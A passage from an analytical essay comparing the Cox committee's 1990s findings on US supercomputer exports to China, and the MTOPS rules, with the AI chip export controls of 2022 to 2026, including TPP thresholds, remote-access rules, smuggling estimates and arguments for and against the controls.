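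The Commerce Department thought this gave computers too much weight. It told GAO that computers were not a "choke point" for military production and that computing power was a secondary consideration for many security applications. When GAO asked for the research behind this view, the department cited only the 1995 Stanford study. By contrast, the Defense Department's list of critical technologies described high-performance computing as important to developing weapons of mass destruction. But the Commerce Department's position was defensible, since the Energy Department had also ranked test data above computing speed.

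### Objections to the finding

One common objection was that American designers had built modern warheads with much weaker computers. *The Cox Committee Report* (Johnston, Panofsky and colleagues, 1999), a critical assessment from Stanford University, made this point about two American weapons whose designs China had allegedly stolen. The W-88 was a compact warhead carried on submarines, and one version of the W-70 was a neutron bomb. The Stanford volume has no chapter on computers and leaves computer export controls to another report from the same center. Wolfgang Panofsky, the physicist who wrote its essay on nuclear weapons, accepted that HPCs could speed up China's weapons development.

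The objection is correct, but it misses the committee's main argument. The committee had already said that designing a warhead did not require an HPC. It was concerned with a country that could no longer test, whereas the designers of the W-88 had been free to test.

Panofsky also reported, more damagingly, that American weapons designers generally agreed that nobody should stockpile a new nuclear device without exploding one first. Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, said that no responsible designer would stockpile a weapon based on foreign codes, which are always incomplete and might even contain deliberate errors. Panofsky added that such codes are full of measured values that apply only to particular designs.

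If the designers were right, the committee was too quick to suggest that machines of 2,000 to 10,000 MTOPS might help China exploit the stolen designs without further tests. Stolen codes would also have been less useful than Cook's table implies, because China could not simply have applied them to its own warheads. The machines could still have helped China maintain tested weapons and make modest changes to them.

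Critics also complained that the committee had heard too few people. In the talk *Cox Report and the Threat from China*, Joseph Cirincione (1999), an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, counted only three witnesses on nuclear security: Notra Trulock, an Energy Department intelligence official; a CIA analyst; and a Los Alamos employee. Cirincione was discussing espionage and did not mention computer exports, but the complaint also applies to the computer chapter. Its notes on nuclear weapons repeatedly cite Cook and one Energy Department intelligence paper. The only other sources they cite are Trulock, the second Stanford study and a memorandum from the US Pacific Command.

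The unanimous vote doesn't add much weight either. John Spratt, a Democratic member of the committee, said on the day of publication that there had been too little time to investigate the alleged espionage independently, and that some statements in the report "will not bear scrutiny". Johnston and colleagues attributed the unanimity to the Democratic leadership's decision to keep the matter out of the coming election campaigns.

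Neither Panofsky nor Cirincione disputed what the committee said about two- and three-dimensional models, so the narrow range of witnesses matters little for the physics. It matters more for the claim that China "has been using" HPCs for nuclear weapons, for which the published chapter cites no source. The committee came closest to describing such use elsewhere in its report, where it said that China had probably developed only "a very modest complement of codes" by feeding its own test data into HPCs. This suggests that some work took place, but does not indicate that the machines were American.

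The committee's published description of the buyers does not mention nuclear warheads, so it does not fill the gap. A missile developer might have passed a machine on to a weapons laboratory, and given the failed checks described earlier, nobody would necessarily have noticed. This possibility is a reason to worry about diversion, but it is not evidence that any took place.

### The problem of proof

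The committee answered the demand for proof by arguing that, without a way to verify use, the United States had "no means of determining" what a Chinese organization did with a particular computer. China had refused inspections for most of the 1990s, so critics could hardly treat the resulting lack of evidence as a sign of innocence.

This reply justifies suspicion, but it doesn't establish that anything happened. It is also slightly overstated, because information can come from other sources. Washington learned of the American computers in Russia's weapons program when the Russian atomic energy ministry announced them, and it learned of the Changsha server without a formal inspection. Intelligence agencies may also have learned something about China that they kept secret. Johnston and colleagues acknowledged that some of the justification for the Cox report's conclusions might be classified,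 so outside readers can't confirm or dismiss the central claim.

The committee found a similar lack of oversight inside the United States. Foreign scientists visiting the weapons laboratories could use computers there that would have needed a license for export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign visitor counts as exporting it to the visitor's country. Yet the laboratories did not rate their computers in MTOPS, and Commerce officials could not remember any license applications from them. One machine that foreigners used was modest by the laboratories' standards but well above the licensing threshold.

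Five universities that supported the weapons laboratories' simulation program also had access to the laboratories' computers. Hundreds of their students and staff could use the machines, and as many as half of them were foreign nationals. The laboratories had no effective way to audit which programs visitors ran, so according to *High Performance Computers* they could not rule out that someone was using the machines to design weapons for China. Johnston and colleagues replied that no report had produced evidence that Chinese scientists had abused their visits.

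### The recommendations and the response

The committee did not ask for an end to computer sales. It supported selling computers to China for commercial purposes, and four of its 38 recommendations dealt with keeping them out of military use. As the Congressional Research Service summarized them, they called for:

- a review by the Energy and Defense Departments of what HPC exports to China meant for national security
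- a yearly threat assessment by the intelligence agencies
- an open system of inspections in China by September 30, 1999, with visits by Americans and without notice
- efforts to persuade other computer-making countries to adopt similar policies

If China failed to set up the inspections, the committee wanted the United States to lower the speed limit for computers sold there, deny licenses or take other measures. It also wanted an independent study of whether the computers' use could be checked better. The reviews would have supplied the assessment of Chinese capabilities that the government had lacked when it raised the limits in 1996. The inspection demand was less realistic, given how long China had refused even announced visits.

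The White House responded to the recommendations in writing on February 1, 1999, and agreed that the country needed effective measures against diversion. On the day the declassified report came out, the press secretary repeated this point in *Release of Cox Report* (1999), but said the administration did not agree with all of the committee's analysis.

The committee had wanted to lower the limits if China did not open up by the end of September, but President Clinton announced in July that he would raise them. Clinton (1999) said in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* that keeping the old controls would hurt exports "without benefiting our national security".

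### Later evidence

Better evidence of American hardware in Chinese nuclear weapons work emerged much later. In February 2015 the Commerce Department began requiring licenses for exports to the National University of Defense Technology, which had received the Sun server in Changsha, and to three Chinese supercomputing centers. The university had used American processors to build two supercomputers, Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and the department said it believed China was using both machines for work on nuclear explosives.

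In January 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons, had obtained American chips at least a dozen times since 2020. The academy had been on the Commerce Department's list of restricted buyers since June 1997. The chips included Intel and Nvidia products widely available on the open market.

Both cases make it more plausible that Chinese weapons designers also wanted American hardware in the 1990s, and that a license requirement would not always have stopped them from getting it. But the cases concern chips made more than a decade after the sales the Cox committee examined. Neither is evidence of where those earlier machines went or how their owners used them.

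## The AI chip controls compared with the MTOPS rules

On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring licenses for sales to China of the most powerful chips used to train artificial intelligence (AI). Like the Cox committee, the bureau said that China used supercomputers to design and test nuclear weapons and missiles. It added that China's military wanted AI trained on the same chips. The MTOPS limits for China had only gone up, whereas the new rule restricted chips that Chinese companies had been buying freely.

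### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it passed two limits, one on its processing speed and one on how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, soon offered China the A800 and H800, which had slower links but could still train large AI models. Exporters also complained that the processing limit depended on the word "operations", which had no agreed definition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), published that October, dropped the limit on links and introduced a new measure, total processing performance (TPP):

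TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions, that a chip can do each second. AI programs consist largely of these steps, and the formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. The bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. In the bureau's example, a chip that does 150 trillion steps per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 2 × 150 × 16, or 4,800, the main limit. Nvidia lists its H200 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each step as two operations, so the H200's TPP is about 989 × 16, or 15,824.

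A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip with a density of 5.92 or more needs a license if its TPP is at least 1,600. Without this test, a manufacturer could have avoided the main limit of 4,800 by replacing one large chip with three small ones. For example, three chips of 270 square millimeters, each with a TPP of 1,600, would do the same work as one chip of about 811 square millimeters with a TPP of 4,800.

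Somewhat weaker data-center chips could go to China if the exporter gave 25 days' notice and officials did not object. The notice requirement began at 2,400 TPP, or at 1,600 TPP for chips with a performance density of at least 3.2. Nvidia then designed the H20 for China with a TPP of 2,368 and a performance density of about 2.9, so the chip needed neither a license nor a notice.

In January 2025, shortly before leaving office, the Biden administration extended licensing to the whole world. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. It sorted countries into three groups. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy with few restrictions, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could expect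 refusal. Every other country had a quota stated in TPP, and chips sold under an ordinary license would count against it, according to the bureau's guidance. Smaller orders needed no license. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a single buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year this way, or about 1,700 H200s.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce this rule. The administration also changed its policy toward China several times. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exporting the H20 to China required a license, and in July it said it would grant licenses. On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would receive a quarter of the revenue.

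The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into effect on January 15. Chips still need a license, but for those with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, officials now judge applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. The exporter must show that American customers will not have to wait, and may ship to China no more than half as many units as it has sold in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export.

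The latest rule took effect on November 19, 2026, and covers renting computing power. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the bureau had decided in 2009, and again in 2014, that selling computing time over a network was not an export. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. Exporters now need a license if they know chips will go to a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP (equivalent to about 760 H200s) to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centers that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a license.

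The same rule formally rescinded most of the January 2025 rule and required licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exclusion for qualifying American-owned buyers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had found a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in those five countries. The bureau is taking public comments until January 19, 2027, so details may change.

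The AI chip controls still have gaps. In *No Red Flags*, a December 4, 2026 analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman pointed out that a Chinese company could still legally build a data center in the United States and use it from abroad. They expected more legislation, including the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control law to remote use.

### The two systems side by side

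| Feature | MTOPS rules for China, 1996–2006 | AI chip rules, 2022–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Object measured | A whole computer | A single chip, and since November 2026 the total a data center supplies to certain customers |
| China's group | Tier 3, about 50 countries under intermediate controls | More than 20 countries under arms embargoes |
| Civilian buyers | Higher limit than military buyers until August 2000 | No higher limit |
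| Notice before some unlicensed sales | 10 days | 25 days |
| Networked machines | Not added together | Added together in some cases |
| Foreign suppliers | Each government decided for itself | American rules also cover many foreign-made chips |
| Main checks | Seller's screening, visits | Seller's and buyer's screening, laboratory tests, visits |

The export rules still rate whole computers as well as using TPP. The limit on adjusted peak performance, the successor to MTOPS, had risen from 0.75 to 29 by October 2023 and was about to rise to 70. That measure excludes arithmetic on shorter numbers, which is most of what an AI chip does. Under the 1990s formula, a chip at the 4,800 TPP limit would rate more than 100 million MTOPS, roughly 600 times the last MTOPS limit for China.

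Like the MTOPS rating, TPP does not account for how fast data moves between processor and memory. The H20 calculates at about a seventh of the H200's speed, but it has fast memory, and memory speed often limits how quickly an AI model can answer questions. A chip that was poor for training could therefore be good for running finished models. The memory limit of January 2026 partly addresses this weakness, but only for chips that already need a license.

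In 1996 officials let sellers decide whether a Chinese customer was civilian, which the Changsha sale showed to be unreliable. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the distinction between civilian and military customers for advanced chips, explaining in 2023 that China's policy of merging military and civilian industry had made purely civilian sales much harder to identify. Its rules depend instead on where a buyer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. That location is easier to determine than a buyer's intentions, but a front company can hide it. The rental rule still depends on what the exporter knows.

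The treatment of linked machines has changed most. The 2022 rule began requiring a license for many items going into a Chinese supercomputer, which it defined by the system's combined speed and the space it occupied. The November 2026 rule adds up the chips serving embargoed customers across data centers that work as one, so an operator can't stay below 12 million TPP by dividing them between buildings. But the total includes only chips that are already controlled. A Chinese company that fills a warehouse with weaker chips still faces no general limit on their combined TPP.

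Foreign substitutes are also harder to find than in the 1990s, when China could turn to Japanese or German manufacturers. The "foreign direct product" rule now extends American licensing requirements to chips made abroad with certain American technology or equipment, which covers most advanced production. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the world's best chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their finest patterns, and the Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019. China's remaining alternative is to make its own chips without those machines.

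### Finding out where a chip is

The laboratory tests required for H200 sales establish what a chip can do, but they take place before it leaves the United States. After that, officials depend on the buyer's screening of its own customers and on site visits. They have more power to insist on these visits than they had in 1998. Under an October 2022 policy, if a foreign government blocks a visit for 60 days, the bureau can put the buyer on a list that brings extra restrictions. If another 60 days pass without a visit, it can add the buyer to its list of buyers who need a license.

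The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require restricted chips to have a way to verify their location. One proposed method uses the chip's response time instead of a satellite receiver. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of the server. If the owner forwards the number to a chip farther away, the answer takes longer to arrive.

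This check could show that a chip supposedly in Singapore was not in Beijing. It could run on the chip itself, whereas the 1990s tags would have needed extra hardware. Real networks are slower than light, so the servers must be fairly close, and an owner who extracts the key could answer from anywhere. A chip with no outside connection cannot respond, which is suspicious but does not reveal its location. A chip in Malaysia would also pass the check even if a Chinese company were renting it.

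Buyers may also object, as the RAND researchers expected them to object to tags. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged tracking and remote shutdown features in the H20. Nvidia denied having built such features.

### The 1990s as a warning

James Lewis, in a 2026 article for CEPA, a Washington research institute, argues that the MTOPS limits failed for two reasons that apply again today. Buyers could combine weaker, uncontrolled chips, and chips improved so steadily that officials had to keep revising the limits. He adds that the restrictions encouraged China to invest in its own chip industry, which he says is now the third largest in the world. He argues that the same thing happened with satellites and drones, and that Turkey built cheaper drones and became a competitor after Washington refused to sell it drones.

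Recent evidence supports each part of this argument. The A800, H800 and H20 were weaker chips that a buyer could use in large numbers. Ordinary products have also started to reach the limit. By 2023 Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, had a TPP above 4,800, and the bureau had to create an exception for consumer chips. When the limits on H20 sales eased in 2025, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the chip, which suggests they now saw dependence on American chips as a risk in itself.

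Lewis is less convincing about how the 1990s rules affected China's industry, because officials refused few sales under them and China had many other reasons to want a chip industry. He also says officials had to keep up with what foreign suppliers could offer, but GAO found few such suppliers. The chips that overtook the limits were mostly American companies' own mass-produced ones.

*Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a different precedent, CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno find that the list of forbidden goods kept growing, which made enforcement harder and gave allies more reason to cheat. The Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway, through smuggling, espionage and third countries. In one case, a Japanese and a Norwegian company sold it the milling machines it needed to make quieter submarine propellers. Washington's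 attempts to punish such sales caused crises with its allies.

They think the present controls are less likely to succeed than those on the Soviet Union. The Soviet economy could not make good use of the technology it acquired, whereas Chinese companies can absorb it and improve on it. American allies also have more trade to lose. The chip rules have expanded in the way they describe, from covering China in October 2022 to requiring licenses for exports to Brazil by November 2026.

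Smuggling supports the argument that the controls leak. Nanos and colleagues estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that would be around a million chips. Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records where imports were made, while Taiwan records where it sent its exports, so Taiwanese servers that reach China through a third country count as trade between the two only in China's figures. China reports 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan does. The servers that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary machines.

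They value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 per server and eight chips in each, that comes to about 220,000 chips, or roughly a fifth of their total. Even that many would be a serious failure of enforcement. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years, other routes and private sources that outsiders can't check.

### The case for the chip controls

Defenders of the AI chip controls can answer that the 1990s never tested a firm limit. Officials raised the threshold in 1996 without evidence that a lower one would fail, and kept raising it as chips improved. In 2022 the government rejected this approach. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead was no longer enough and that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible". When the Bureau of Industry and Security revised the rule a year later,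 it kept the performance threshold of 4,800 and also restricted weaker chips. It refused to give exporters six months to adapt, because Chinese buyers would have used the time to stockpile.

The AI chip controls also target a better chokepoint than the MTOPS rules did. In the 1990s, ordinary computer shops sold the parts for a powerful cluster. The bureau says it chose "key gateway items" that China needed and could not make. It conceded that the restrictions might help Chinese suppliers, but a new supplier still needs chipmaking machines. Lind and Mastanduno, though skeptical of the controls, cite reports that equipment shortages have caused severe bottlenecks for Chinese chipmakers and reduced their output of usable chips.

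In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, could make no more than 200,000 of them that year. Some industry estimates were much higher. But if Nanos and colleagues are even roughly right about smuggling, Chinese buyers paid high prices and took legal risks to get foreign chips, which they would hardly have done if domestic chips had met their needs. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, had said in 2024 that its problem was never money but the ban on advanced chips.

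Linking processors is also a less effective way around the limits than it was in 1998, because AI needs so much computing. The Avalon cluster needed only 70 processors to pass the civilian limit. To match 100,000 H200s by TPP, a company would need about 670,000 H20s, with the buildings, electricity and network to run them. This would be possible but much more expensive, and every additional link would waste some of the chips' speed. Delay may also hurt an AI company racing its competitors much more than a weapons laboratory, which loses little if its answer comes a few weeks late. The company also needs computing power again each time it trains a model or serves more users.

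On this view, a control can succeed even if China eventually gets good chips. One critic of the 2022 rule told the bureau that China would probably develop the chips it needed, though "at significant cost and on a slower timeline". A defender would consider that outcome close to success. Lind and Mastanduno's own history gives this view some support. It includes a Pentagon official's 1978 estimate that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years over Soviet electronics. How much they contributed is uncertain, because the Soviet economy was inefficient for other reasons.

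The January 2026 decision weakens this case because it lets officials approve chips with more than three times the TPP of the 2022 limit. A delay is less useful if the government allows sales of the faster chip before the delay has had its effect. The limit of 21,000 TPP also fits existing products, as the MTOPS limits did. The bureau named the H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify.

William Reinsch, who ran the export controls at the Commerce Department in the 1990s, thinks supporters of strict controls and supporters of free sales are both wrong. His 2026 column for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, responds to new American export controls on the AI company Anthropic's most advanced models. He argues that strict controls deprive American companies of the revenue they need to develop their next products and drive customers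 to alternatives that may eventually be better, and he includes high-performance computers among his examples. But he also argues that if companies sell freely, the technology will reach China and Russia through careless sellers or criminals. He says such leaks mattered less in the 1990s, when the United States had no hostile rival close behind it.

Reinsch sees neither option as clearly better and prefers to "run faster", meaning that the United States should put its effort into innovation. That advice leaves open which chips to license. His point about rivals is a reason not to treat the 1990s as a simple model, because the same amount of leakage could do more harm now. Lost sales also do more damage now, since a Chinese competitor may be ready to take them.
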